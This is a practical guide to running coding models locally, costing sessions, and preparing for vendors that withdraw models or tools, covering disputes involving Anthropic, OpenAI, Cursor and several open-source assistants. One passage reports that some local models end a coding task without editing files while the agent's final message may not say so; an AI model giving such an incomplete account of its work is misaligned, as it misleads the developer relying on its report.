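A suitable laptop is the cheapest place to start for someone who already owns one. Ollama lists *inkling-2-mini* as a 20 GB download for Macs with at least 32 GB of memory. The editor, browser and test programs also need memory. Böckeler comfortably ran models of 15 to 25 GB on a 48 GB MacBook, but had to close other applications at nearly 30 GB. On a 64 GB machine, a 48 GB model worked well at first and then crashed. Ordinary office laptops with Intel's built-in graphics can run an 8-billion-parameter model, but Red Hat (2026) warns that it is slow even on the latest hardware.

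A workstation or small desktop machine leaves the laptop's memory free. Raschka runs agents mostly on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI work, partly to keep a Mac from getting too hot. The client can stay on the laptop and reach the model through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection between the two machines. This command makes the other machine's Ollama server available on the laptop:

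`ssh -N -L 11434:127.0.0.1:11434 user@machine`

The table gives measured writing speeds. AMD tested its own products, and the figure for Inkling comes from Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026).

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Qwen3.8-27B | up to 24.5 | AMD |
| AMD Radeon AI PRO R9700, 32 GB | Qwen3.8-27B | up to 51.8 | AMD |
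| RTX 5090, 32 GB | Qwen3.6-27B, 5-bit | 55 | Hessling |
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 30 | Raschka |
| Mac Mini | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 40 | Raschka |
| Two RTX 3090s | Inkling 2 Mini | about 200 | Botmonster Tech |

The testers used different prompts and serving programs, so small differences between their results mean little. Raschka used long prompts, which lower the speed, and considers anything above 20 to 30 tokens a second reasonable for agent work. The serving program matters too. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* concludes that extra memory cannot make up for bottlenecks in the software.

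A shared server suits an organisation whose developers would otherwise each need an expensive machine. In *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, McNulty and Copeland (2026) describe one at Caktus, a web development company some of whose clients forbid outside AI services. The server has a 96 GB card that runs Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits for up to 16 sessions at once, and a 32 GB card that runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a faster mixture-of-experts model, for one user at a time. Staff use the faster model for everyday work and Qwen3.8-27B for planning and long sessions. They report 200 to 250 tokens a second, fast enough that they no longer think about speed.

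Sharing is efficient because the GPU can read the weights once and generate a token for every active session, but each session needs its own cache. The 8-bit weights take 27 GB of the large card, which leaves at most 69 GB for caches. At 32 KiB per token, that holds about 2.1 million tokens, or 130,000 for each of 16 sessions. The 16 sessions could not all use the full 262,144-token window at the same time.

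Running the server also makes the employer a model provider, which must decide who can read the logs and how long to keep them. Caktus makes its models available only on a private network and confines agents with unrestricted permissions to isolated virtual machines that have no access to client code or data.

### Setting it up

1. **Choose a model that fits.** Add the size of the file, the cache for at least 64K tokens and a gigabyte or two of working memory. On a laptop, add what the other programs need. Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini both have the Apache 2.0 licence.

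2. **Choose a quantisation.** A 4-bit version is the usual starting point, and an 8-bit version is safer if there is room. Most serving programs for personal computers read files in the GGUF format. Macs can also use Apple's MLX format, which may be faster.

3. **Install a serving program.** Ollama and LM Studio are the simplest for one person. vLLM, which Caktus uses, is better for a group. With Ollama, `ollama pull qwen3.6:35b` downloads Raschka's model, and adding `-mlx` to the name gets the version for Macs.

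4. **Raise the context limit.** This is the number of tokens the server will accept in one conversation, including the answer. Böckeler could sometimes manage small tasks with 32K but often needed 64K.

5. **Connect the client.** Most open clients accept any server that uses OpenAI's interface. For Ollama the address is normally `127.0.0.1:11434/v1`, where 127.0.0.1 means "this computer". The model's name must match the one on the server exactly. Set the client's second, cheaper model to a local one too. Ollama can also do the whole step for some clients: `ollama launch opencode --model inkling-2-mini` starts OpenCode with that model.

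6. **Turn off the client's own reporting.** In Qwen Code, Raschka sets `usageStatisticsEnabled` and the telemetry option `enabled` to `false` in the settings file. Raschka also turns off automatic updates, which prevents unreviewed changes but means installing security fixes by hand.

7. **Check where requests go.** Disconnect the internet and ask the agent for a small edit. If it works, the local model can do the job alone. Then reconnect, stop the local server and ask again. This time the request should fail, and if an answer arrives, it came from somewhere else. Finally, record the traffic during a realistic task, as in the audit described earlier, since neither test reveals telemetry.

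### When a local setup fails

Local setups break in ways that hosted services mostly hide from users. Georgi Gerganov, who created the serving program llama.cpp, explained in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that different people develop the client, the server and everything between them. He warned that what a user sees is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way".

A context limit that is too low is easily mistaken for a bad model, though it is the easiest fault to fix. The answer stops in the middle of its reasoning, or the agent loses track of the task because the server has dropped the start of the conversation. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, found that LM Studio's default limit of 8,192 tokens ran out while the model was reasoning about even mundane problems. Some harnesses send a first request that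 already exceeds that limit.

Malformed tool calls show up as repeated errors, or as a block of code in the chat instead of an action. Böckeler saw models write `file.path` where the harness required `filePath`, though they could often correct themselves. Correct calls are harder to make because harnesses use different names for the same parameter. The text that an edit should replace is `old_text` in Pi, `oldString` in OpenCode and apparently `old_string` in Claude Code.

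The problem may also be in the chat template, a file that specifies how the server arranges messages and tools for a particular model. McNulty and Copeland use corrected templates from a volunteer project because Qwen's official ones had bugs. It is therefore worth trying another template or harness before giving up on a model.

Some models finish a coding task without editing any files. Botmonster Tech reports that Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks but ranked below it in the first independent test of real work, because it read the code and never edited a file. The agent's final message may not mention this, so it helps to check the list of changed files.

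A fallback to a cloud model is more serious, because the setup appears to work well. OpenCode comes with a hosted model, which Red Hat advises against because it doesn't keep data private. But a developer following Red Hat's own instructions could end up using it by accident. The instructions say to download `qwen3:14b` with Ollama, but the sample configuration names a different model and port 8001, which Ollama doesn't normally use. A developer who copies the configuration will probably get an error, and may then pick whichever model in the menu works.

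The client may have switched from the local model to a hosted one if text appears faster than the machine's memory bandwidth allows, or while the GPU is idle. Deleting unused access keys from the client helps prevent this, but it won't block a hosted model that needs no key.

Small models also get stuck in loops. Böckeler often saw reasoning that repeated itself, with one "Wait" or "Actually" after another. Qwen suggests raising the presence penalty, a setting that discourages the model from reusing words, to between 0 and 2. High values can make the model mix languages and slightly lower its quality. If the harness limits time or repeated actions, the run at least ends.

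Reducing a model's reasoning can also help. Qwen3.8-27B uses its "extra high" reasoning level by default. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it took 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of drawing. With reasoning off, it took 137 seconds, though the drawing was worse. Willison recommends starting with low reasoning or none, and Böckeler found that older models wrote code as well or slightly better without reasoning. Qwen cautions that low reasoning can lengthen a task with many steps, because the model makes more mistakes and has to retry. Developers can compare reasoning levels on a few of their own tasks to see which works best.

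### What local models can do

Böckeler's second article, *Experiences with local models for coding* (2026), gives the most detailed account of small models in daily use. Böckeler repeated two small tasks with several models. One task was to sort a bar chart and change its labels. Gemma 4 26B, a Google model, did best when Böckeler worked with it by hand but failed all three automated runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed both of its automated runs.

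The other task was to add a chart of countries to a script. Qwen failed five of seven runs on the 48 GB laptop, each time leaving out the labels. On the 64 GB laptop, with the same settings, it failed only once. Böckeler wonders whether the larger machine loaded more of the model's experts, but the number of experts in use is normally fixed in the model's settings, regardless of free memory. The difference could plausibly be due to chance. If the second set also had seven runs, identical setups would differ this much about one time in ten.

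In everyday work, Böckeler found the same model good for adding content to a website and often adequate for short scripts and small, well-defined changes. It started well when building a game from a Claude model's plan but failed when the logic became more complex. A colleague, Jigar Jani, does almost all his coding with the model on a 48 GB MacBook, working on a real Python and React project. He has added tools that help it search the code, and he stresses the need for careful review.

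Other testers also disagree about how well local models handle coding. On Raschka's five small problems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved four in Qwen Code and all five in Claude Code. *Local AI Is Not Ready for Coding. Yet?* describes harder work in OpenCode on a MacBook with 128 GB of memory, and concludes that a model small enough to run on the laptop can't do that work.

All of these trials used models older than Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August 2026. Qwen reports that it solves 42.2 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, compared with 13.3 per cent for the previous version. But Qwen ran that test with a 256K context window, four times what fits on a 24 GB card, so someone with such a card may not get the published performance on long tasks.

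### What a session costs

Whether local hardware saves money depends on the price of the hosted sessions it replaces. Take an agent session of 50 steps that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step. By the formula given earlier for resent conversations, its requests contain

50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 50 × 49 / 2 = 3,450,000

input tokens. Only 118,000 of these are new, and the other 3,332,000 are repeats. Prices vary between models and change often, so the table uses example rates of $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 for input that the provider has cached, and $15 for output. It assumes 400 tokens of output per step.

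| | No discount for repeats | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| Repeated input | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Output | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| **Total** | **$10.65** | **$1.65** |

The discounted total is close to Amazon's average cost per task for Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Amazon's tasks may have been quite different.

Input tokens also far outnumber output tokens in real sessions. Raschka recorded a Claude Code run that used 578,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens over 25 turns. With the same local models, Claude Code used the most tokens on average and Codex the fewest, so switching clients can reduce token use without changing the model.

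On a local machine, repeated text adds time rather than expense. Reading all 3.45 million input tokens at 1,850 tokens a second would take 31 minutes. With prompt caching, the server would read only the 118,000 new tokens, which would take about one minute. Writing the 20,000 output tokens at Hessling's 55 tokens a second would take another six minutes.

### When owned hardware pays for itself

Let *H* be the price of the hardware minus its resale value, *m* the number of months it will be in use, *E* the monthly cost of electricity, *S* the monthly cost of staff time, and *c* the price of the hosted session that each local one replaces. Owning the hardware is cheaper above

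*n* = (*H*/*m* + *E* + *S*) / *c*

sessions a month.

If a developer buys a $3,600 machine and keeps it for three years, the hardware costs $100 a month. If the machine draws 400 watts for 100 hours a month, it uses 40 kilowatt-hours, which cost $8 at an assumed $0.20 each. Two hours of maintenance a month at $60 an hour add $120. The total is $228 a month, so the developer needs about 138 sessions a month at $1.65 each to break even. Without the caching discount for repeated text, 21 or 22 sessions would be enough, so a comparison that ignores caching greatly overstates the financial case for local hardware.

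Electricity adds little to the cost. TerminalBytes measured 64 watts for a Mac Studio's GPU as it generated text, which would cost little more than a dollar a month at the same rate and hours. Staff time matters most, but a hobbyist who enjoys the maintenance and counts that time as free would break even at about 65 sessions.

The break-even point of 138 sessions a month applies if the local model replaces a more expensive one. The developer could also pay a host to run the same small model. If hosting cost a tenth as much as the more expensive model, the break-even point would rise to about 1,380 sessions a month. At seven minutes each, the machine could complete only about 840 in its 100 hours, so it would never recover its cost by running one session at a time. The developer would need another reason to own it, such as privacy or offline use.

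Failed sessions also raise the break-even point. If a third of the local attempts fail and the developer repeats them with a hosted model, each attempt saves only two-thirds of *c* on average, and the break-even point rises by half, from 138 to about 207.

Subscriptions are harder to beat on price. Ellis puts the top individual coding plans at about $200 a month and considers them subsidised. If the machine completely replaced such a plan, it would save $72 a month after electricity and maintenance and recover its price in 50 months. Few of the results above suggest that a small model could fully replace one.

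An organisation can spread the costs across its developers. Suppose a shared server costs $18,000, lasts three years, draws 900 watts for 200 hours a month, and takes eight hours of staff time a month. At the same rates, the monthly cost is $500 for hardware, $36 for electricity and $480 for staff time. The total of $1,016 equals the cost of 616 sessions at $1.65 each. Ten developers would reach that number with about three sessions each per working day, which is easy if the local model is good enough for that much of their work.

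Heavy users who pay by the token have the most to gain. Ellis reports that Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month per developer for each tool. Ten developers at that limit would spend $15,000 a month on one tool, and moving a tenth of their work to the server would recover its price in about 18 months. Ellis's own card paid for itself in two or three months, far faster than it would have if one person had only cancelled a subscription. Ellis sees the strongest case for local models in heavy, automated work, such as agents that run in loops.

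## Preparing for a supplier that withdraws a model

A developer can lose access to a hosted model without breaking a rule or missing a payment, because the models offered in an editor such as Cursor depend on contracts between the editor's vendor and the model providers. The developer is not a party to these contracts and usually cannot read them. Several disputes since June 2025 show how such access ends and how much warning users get.

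### Windsurf and Anthropic's rivals

Windsurf, a coding editor, offered Claude models through capacity it bought from Anthropic. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of that capacity for its Claude 3 models. According to VentureBeat, Windsurf's team said it had less than a week's notice. Windsurf stopped offering Claude directly to free users, let customers use Claude with their own Anthropic keys, and promoted Google's Gemini instead. Paying users regained direct access some weeks later.

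Anthropic's reasons were unrelated to those users. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for long-term customers. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

Anthropic has also cut off rivals directly. It ended OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025, after OpenAI had used Claude to benchmark its own models. In January 2026, xAI staff lost access to Claude in Cursor, although other Cursor customers still had it. An xAI co-founder told them that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy on its major competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. A company that sells AI products should read that clause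 before making Claude its only model.

### Claude subscriptions in OpenCode

The January 2026 dispute over OpenCode was about price. Anthropic sells Claude through flat monthly subscriptions and through its API, which charges per token. A flat price works for the seller as long as most subscribers use much less than the maximum, but an agent that codes and tests all night can use a great deal. The top subscription cost $200 a month, while a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, quoted by VentureBeat, estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

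Subscribers sign in to Claude Code through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for an account without seeing its password. Anthropic intended this sign-in for its own client, but OpenCode and similar tools also used it and identified themselves as Claude Code, so the flat-rate subscription covered their requests. In January Anthropic tightened its checks and blocked these requests. Its abuse filters also banned some customers' accounts by mistake, and the company said it was reversing those bans.

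Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside harnesses cause bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic cannot diagnose, and that users then blame the model. Many developers thought the real reason was cost. Both explanations are plausible. The results in the section on choosing a model support part of Shihipar's, since they show that a harness can make the same model look much worse. But the difficulty of diagnosing problems doesn't explain why Anthropic kept accepting OpenCode's requests from customers who paid by the token.

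Opinion was mostly against the block. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called it "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, because it could have closed users' accounts or charged them API prices for past use.

OpenCode's developers responded with a $200 monthly plan that reportedly provided access to Claude through a business API gateway. They also turned to OpenAI, which took the opposite approach to Anthropic's. Dax Raad, OpenCode's creator, announced that the two companies would work together to let Codex subscribers use their subscriptions directly in OpenCode. OpenAI clearly stood to gain a rival's unhappy customers, but that incentive may not last. The announcement came from OpenCode, so anyone who plans around this arrangement should check OpenAI's current terms.

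### The rules for Claude subscriptions since May 2026

Anthropic's next change concerned programs that run Claude Code for a subscriber. The editor Zed, for example, can show Claude Code in its window. Other programs use the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building on Claude Code's harness, or the command `claude -p`, which runs Claude Code from a script. These programs differ from OpenCode, which has its own harness.

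On 13 May 2026 Anthropic announced that from 15 June such use would no longer count against the ordinary subscription limits. It would instead draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, spent at API prices. Zed (2026) called this a major cost increase for heavy users. It estimated that subscriptions had provided roughly 15 to 30 times as much agent use as the same money bought through the API. Zed sells a competing agent and did not show how it calculated the figure, but it is hard to doubt that heavy users would pay more. At the $1.65 a session calculated earlier, a $20 credit would cover 12 sessions a month.

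The change also depended on where a subscriber ran Claude Code. Running it in Zed's own agent window would have used the credit, while running it in a terminal inside Zed would have kept the ordinary limits.

Anthropic suspended the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start. Its help page, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, gives the current position:

- The Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still draw on the subscription's limits when the user signs in with a Claude plan. Anthropic describes the June change as paused, so it may return.
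- Since 7 October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits. These cover the Claude API, Anthropic's managed agents, the Agent SDK and `claude -p`, provided the user runs them with an API key from the linked account.

The page does not list the third-party apps that may use a subscription or withdraw the January block, so it would be a mistake to read it as permission for every client. The October credits offer a safer route because OpenCode needs a Claude API key anyway. A Max subscriber should be able to spend the credit there and pay metered prices after it runs out. The Pro plan is not on the October list.

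### SpaceX, OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, which makes Cursor, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, so OpenAI now had a competitor as a customer.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited Twitter's breach of a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both complaints were about Musk's other companies, and OpenAI praised Cursor's team.

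Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the companies were talking. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* reports that he also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years.

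Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. A year earlier, Anthropic had cut off Windsurf because a rival might buy it. This time a rival had already bought Cursor, but Anthropic had a partnership with the buyer. Users therefore can't predict a supplier's decision from an editor's ownership alone.

OpenAI could stop supplying Cursor because their contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of control (a change in who owns the company). OpenAI's post doesn't give the length of that window, but the cutoff date fell exactly 90 days after the sale closed, which suggests it was 90 days. Developers had 76 days' warning, and European law would not have given them more. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's cloud-switching rules protect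 customers when they choose to leave a provider, but not when the provider withdraws.

The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and had announced no new date by the start of December, according to *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (Reuters, 2026) confirms that the editor will carry the GPT-6 family, and *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this includes Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections on how customers can use its models and outputs.

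A team that ignored the notice lost nothing, because the loss of OpenAI's models that other teams spent the autumn preparing for didn't happen. But no team could have known that on 11 November, and the new access depends on a contract between two companies whose leaders were in court against each other earlier this year.

SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor to Grok Build on 30 November, two days before the agreement. Bonifacic (2026) notes in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor kept Cursor's harness. The Grok Build CLI now runs on that harness too, and it supports models from Anthropic and Google as well as several open-weight models. From 7 December, teams that call the agent from Slack or GitHub have to write @Build instead of @Cursor, but existing command-line scripts should keep working.

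A vendor can also switch a user to a different model without withdrawing any. In July 2026, a bug let Cursor's promotion for Grok 4.5 override the model a user had selected and turn Grok back on after the user had disabled it. In the forum thread *Cursor IDE force enabling Grok 4.5 and setting as default model*, Cursor's staff said they had ended the promotion, but the user who had complained followed their instructions and reported that the editor was still switching to Grok.

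### What a personal key restores in Cursor

Constantin writes that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cutoff by bringing their own API keys and paying standard prices. But this might not have restored the models developers most wanted. According to Cursor's *Bring your own API key*, an OpenAI key works only with standard chat models that do not use extended reasoning, and OpenAI's strongest coding models reason before they answer. An Anthropic key works with every Claude model in Anthropic's API.

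| Feature | With a personal key |
|---|---|
| Chat with the key provider's models | Works, within the limits above; the provider bills the user |
| Tab completion | Still uses Cursor's own model, under the Cursor plan |
| Composer, Cursor's own larger model | The key does not unlock it |
| Auto mode, which picks a model for the user | Ignores the key and uses Cursor's built-in models |
| Cursor's zero data retention | Does not apply; the key provider's terms do |

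It is less clear whether Cursor's agent works with a personal API key. An answer in *Need clarification with my own API key*, on Cursor's forum, says that Agent always runs through the Cursor subscription. Another, in *The use of OWN API KEY*, says only that a Gemini key won't unlock agent requests to other companies' models, which implies that it may work for Gemini. Anyone counting on a key as a backup should try an agent task with it beforehand.

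A personal key doesn't make the editor independent of its vendor either. Requests still pass through Cursor's servers, so the key is useless if those servers are down or the vendor drops the feature. Team and Enterprise customers also pay Cursor $0.25 per million tokens for most outside models, even with their own key. The fee applies in full to cached tokens. It would add about $0.87 to the 50-step session priced earlier at $1.65.

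### How much an open client helps

People often recommend open clients as protection against losing a supplier. The table compares what happened in each dispute.

| Dispute | Access that ended | What still worked | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Most of the Claude capacity that Windsurf bought | A personal Anthropic key; Gemini | Less than a week |
| xAI staff, January 2026 | Claude in Cursor | Models from other providers | None reported |
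| OpenCode, January 2026 | Claude through a subscription | A Claude API key; Claude Code; other providers | None reported |
| Cursor, August 2026 | None in the end | OpenAI's models, throughout | 76 days |

OpenCode's source code was open throughout its dispute, but this did not preserve subscription access to Claude. Anthropic controlled access on its server, and changing the client gave nobody a right to the service. Subscribers who used Anthropic's closed client noticed no difference, so the closed product was more reliable for them.

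A purchased API key preserved access because it gave the user a direct contract with Anthropic that allowed other clients. The key worked in Windsurf, a closed editor, as well as in OpenCode, so the protection came from the contract rather than the client's licence. That protection is limited, because Anthropic ended OpenAI's direct API access and providers retire old models on their own schedules.

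The open client did make it easier to change suppliers. An OpenCode user could select a GPT model the same afternoon and keep their commands, project settings and habits, while someone who depended on Claude Code would have had to learn another tool. Some closed products offer much of this too. Cursor's users, for example, could have moved to Claude or Gemini without changing editors. But Cursor's vendor decides which providers it supports, while users of an open client can add any provider with a compatible interface, including a server in their own office.

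### Downloaded weights and the law

A model provider cannot recall weights that someone has already downloaded. The Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gives anyone who follows its conditions irrevocable copyright permission. Alibaba could release later versions under stricter terms, but it could not impose those terms on copies people already have. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting service lack this security, because the host can remove the model.

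Governments and employers can still forbid people to use a model they possess. This comes up most often with Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones. In early 2025 the governor of Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state-owned devices, and Australia's government barred DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" from its systems. The wording of such rules matters because a ban on "products" could cover the weights, even when an employer runs them on its own server. A ban on an app is aimed mainly at data that reaches a Chinese company, which does not happen in that case.

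American pressure on these developers increased in September 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November 2026 (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

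The advisory makes an accusation about how the companies trained their models, but does not itself make running them unlawful. It does make later restrictions more likely, and a cautious employer or government customer may ban the models before any law does. A team that relies on Qwen or Kimi should test a substitute from another country. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, and Google's Gemma models run on similar hardware. Organisations that exclude Chinese models should also ask what a vendor's own model is based on, since Cursor built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi.

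### Instructions and tools that can move

Much of the work of changing assistants lies in moving what a team has written for the old one. Three open formats reduce it.

AGENTS.md is a plain text file in the repository that contains instructions for agents on how to build and test the project, which conventions to follow and which files to leave alone. Any client that looks for the file can use it. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, which can be a single line that imports AGENTS.md, so the instructions don't have to be maintained in two places.

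The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting assistants to outside services. A team that writes an MCP server for its issue tracker can use it with any client that supports the protocol. The list of servers is less portable, because clients store it in different files and layouts. It helps to keep a plain record of each server's start command, address and the names of the passwords it needs, without the passwords themselves.

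The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects an editor to an agent, so a developer can replace one and keep the other. Zed develops it with JetBrains and others, and lists OpenCode, Codex and Cursor among the agents that run in its editor through ACP. The protocol does not control what a provider charges, though Zed promotes it as a defence against any one provider's pricing. Anthropic's May plan, for example, would have charged more for using Claude Code through ACP.

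Proprietary tools have adopted these formats too, because the formats make it easier to win customers from competitors. Chatly's *xAI Launches Grok Build in Early Beta* reports that the early Grok Build CLI read AGENTS.md files and MCP settings directly from a repository and supported ACP. The CLI has changed harness since then, so a team should test that these features still work before depending on them.

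When a team switches clients, past sessions, stored "memories", search indexes and permission rules usually stay behind in the old one. Permission rules need the most care, because a new client with looser defaults may run commands without the approval that the old one required. Prompts also need retesting, since instructions tuned for one model can work badly with another.

### A plan for continuity

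Windsurf had less than a week's notice, so a plan that takes two months to carry out is too slow. Most of the slow work can be done beforehand, and much of it is paperwork.

1. List every model the team uses and how it reaches it: through an editor's plan, a personal subscription, a company key or a local server. Write down who holds the contract with the model provider. Replace personal subscriptions in automated jobs with company keys, because an abuse filter can close a personal account overnight and the employer may have no standing to appeal.

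2. Move project instructions into AGENTS.md and tool connections into MCP, and store both in the repository. Check that a second client can read them by giving it one small task.

3. Open an account with a second model provider and get its contract approved for the same code. Switching models in an open client takes minutes, but legal review and a zero-retention agreement can take weeks. The second provider should be independent of the first. Claude through Amazon's cloud may survive a quarrel between Anthropic and an editor's vendor, but it won't help if Anthropic withdraws the model.

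4. Run the second model on the team's own test tasks, as described in the section on choosing a model, and record its success rate and cost. Set a spending limit on the key that is high enough for a normal week. A team that moves from a flat subscription to metered access may face a much larger bill.

5. Store an open-weight model that the team has permission to use and hardware to run. Keep the licence, the chat template, the settings and a working version of the serving program with the weights, along with a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. Larger models can be worth storing as well. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters take about 550 GB at 4 bits each, which fits on an inexpensive disk, and the team could rent a server to run them.

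6. Rehearse once a year. Block the main provider for a few developers for a day and have them do real work, first with the second provider and then with the stored model and no internet connection. Measure how long it takes to complete the first task, and note everything that fails. Likely culprits are expired keys, scripts that name a particular model, and a local server whose context limit has gone back to its default.

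An extra rehearsal makes sense when a supplier changes owner, because OpenAI's notice came only two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase. The team should also use the rehearsal to decide which work the stored model can handle and which would have to wait.

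## Judging the project behind an open-source tool

A team can lose its coding assistant as well as the model it uses. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the owners of four open-source assistants (Cody, Void, Roo Code and Continue) closed them to most users, stopped work on them or sold them to a competitor.

In each case the licence still let people keep, read and change the version they had, whoever owned the project later. But neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 requires anyone to fix bugs, run a server or adapt the client to new models. The owner also keeps the name. Apache 2.0 explicitly excludes trademark rights, and OpenCode asks developers who use "opencode" in the name of a related project to state that they have no connection with its team. An extension's marketplace listing belongs to the account that published it, so somebody who starts a fork (a separate project built from a copy of the code)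 cannot send updates to the original's users, who have to hear about the fork and install it themselves.

### What happened to four projects

Sourcegraph, a code-search company, published Cody under Apache 2.0. In July 2025 it ended the plans for individuals, kept the product for large customers and steered everyone else towards Amp, a newer, closed-source agent. Void was an open-source editor built on VS Code as an alternative to Cursor. Its developers paused work in 2025 to try other ideas, so anyone who still uses it must go without VS Code's later security fixes or merge them by hand.

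Roo Code's users had an easier time. Roo Code was a VS Code extension that worked as an agent, and it had begun as a fork of Cline. Roo Code (2026) announced on 20 April that the extension, its cloud service and its model router would end on 15 May. The extension had passed 3 million downloads, but the team no longer believed that editors were the future of coding and moved to Roomote, which runs agents in the cloud. In June, Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, listed Roomote at $899 a month for each parallel agent.

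Roo Code gave users 25 days' notice and promised refunds for unused balances. The final version of the extension still installs, but Roo Code no longer maintains it. Roo Code recommended Cline, which had adopted many of its features, and volunteers offered a fork called ZooCode. A third option was Kilo Code, which started as a fork of Roo Code in 2025. According to Kilo (2026), users could keep their custom modes, project rules and MCP connections with few changes. Kilo had rebuilt its main extension on OpenCode's server a few weeks earlier, so its older 5.x version was the closest match to Roo Code.

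Kilo wanted those customers, and it wrote that "three million developers" needed a new agent, although the figure was for downloads. Still, the forks kept the product going, largely because they already had developers and marketplace listings before Roo Code closed, and few teams could have started a fork from nothing in 25 days.

Continue ended differently, with a sale to Cursor in June 2026. It had let developers connect a model of their choice in VS Code, JetBrains editors or a terminal. After the sale, people who had chosen Continue to avoid Cursor were now using a Cursor product. Digital Today reported that users could export their hosted data until 15 July, after which Continue would delete it. The developers polished the code, released a final version 2.0.0 and made the repository read-only.

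Continue describes the code as freely available "as a foundation for others", but no new maintainer took over the project. DEV.co, which evaluates open-source tools, expects no more security patches. It suggests that anyone who keeps using Continue for sensitive work should consider a private fork and update its dependencies. The licence allows this and a large company could afford it, but a single developer would do better to switch to another tool. The old version will probably work with a local model for some time, until a change in the editor or the model server breaks it.

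### Six checks on four projects

The following table compares four active or recently active projects.

| | OpenCode | Cline | Aider | goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Who runs it | Anomaly, a company | Cline, a company | Paul Gauthier, its creator | A Linux Foundation project, since December 2025 |
| Income | Model access and subscriptions | Model credits and business plans | No paid service | No paid service; employers lend developers |
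| Contributors | 950 (September 2026) | – | Mostly one author | 4,280 (July 2026) |
| Releases | 1.3.0 in March 2026, past 2.3.2 by late 2026 | Command-line version 2.4.0 in February 2026 | 0.86 in August 2025, then none for months | About one a week, June to November 2026 |
| Security reports | One from November 2025 got no reply | One from 1 January 2026 waited until 9 February | – | Written policy; fixes listed in release notes |

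1. Read the licence and any contributor agreement, the terms that people accept when they submit code. Under MIT or Apache 2.0, Anomaly or Cline could close its next version without asking its contributors. An agreement matters more under the GPL. If it lets the company relicense contributions, the company can sell a closed version while everyone else has to keep publishing theirs. The governance rules of goose leave copyright with the contributors and require no such transfer.

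2. Find out who employs the main developers. One employer can stop a project with a single decision, as Roo Code's did. In January 2026 the *Goose Project Health Report* counted seven core maintainers, at least four of them from Block, the payments company that created goose. Aider depends on one person's time, which is a risk even if that person never sells.

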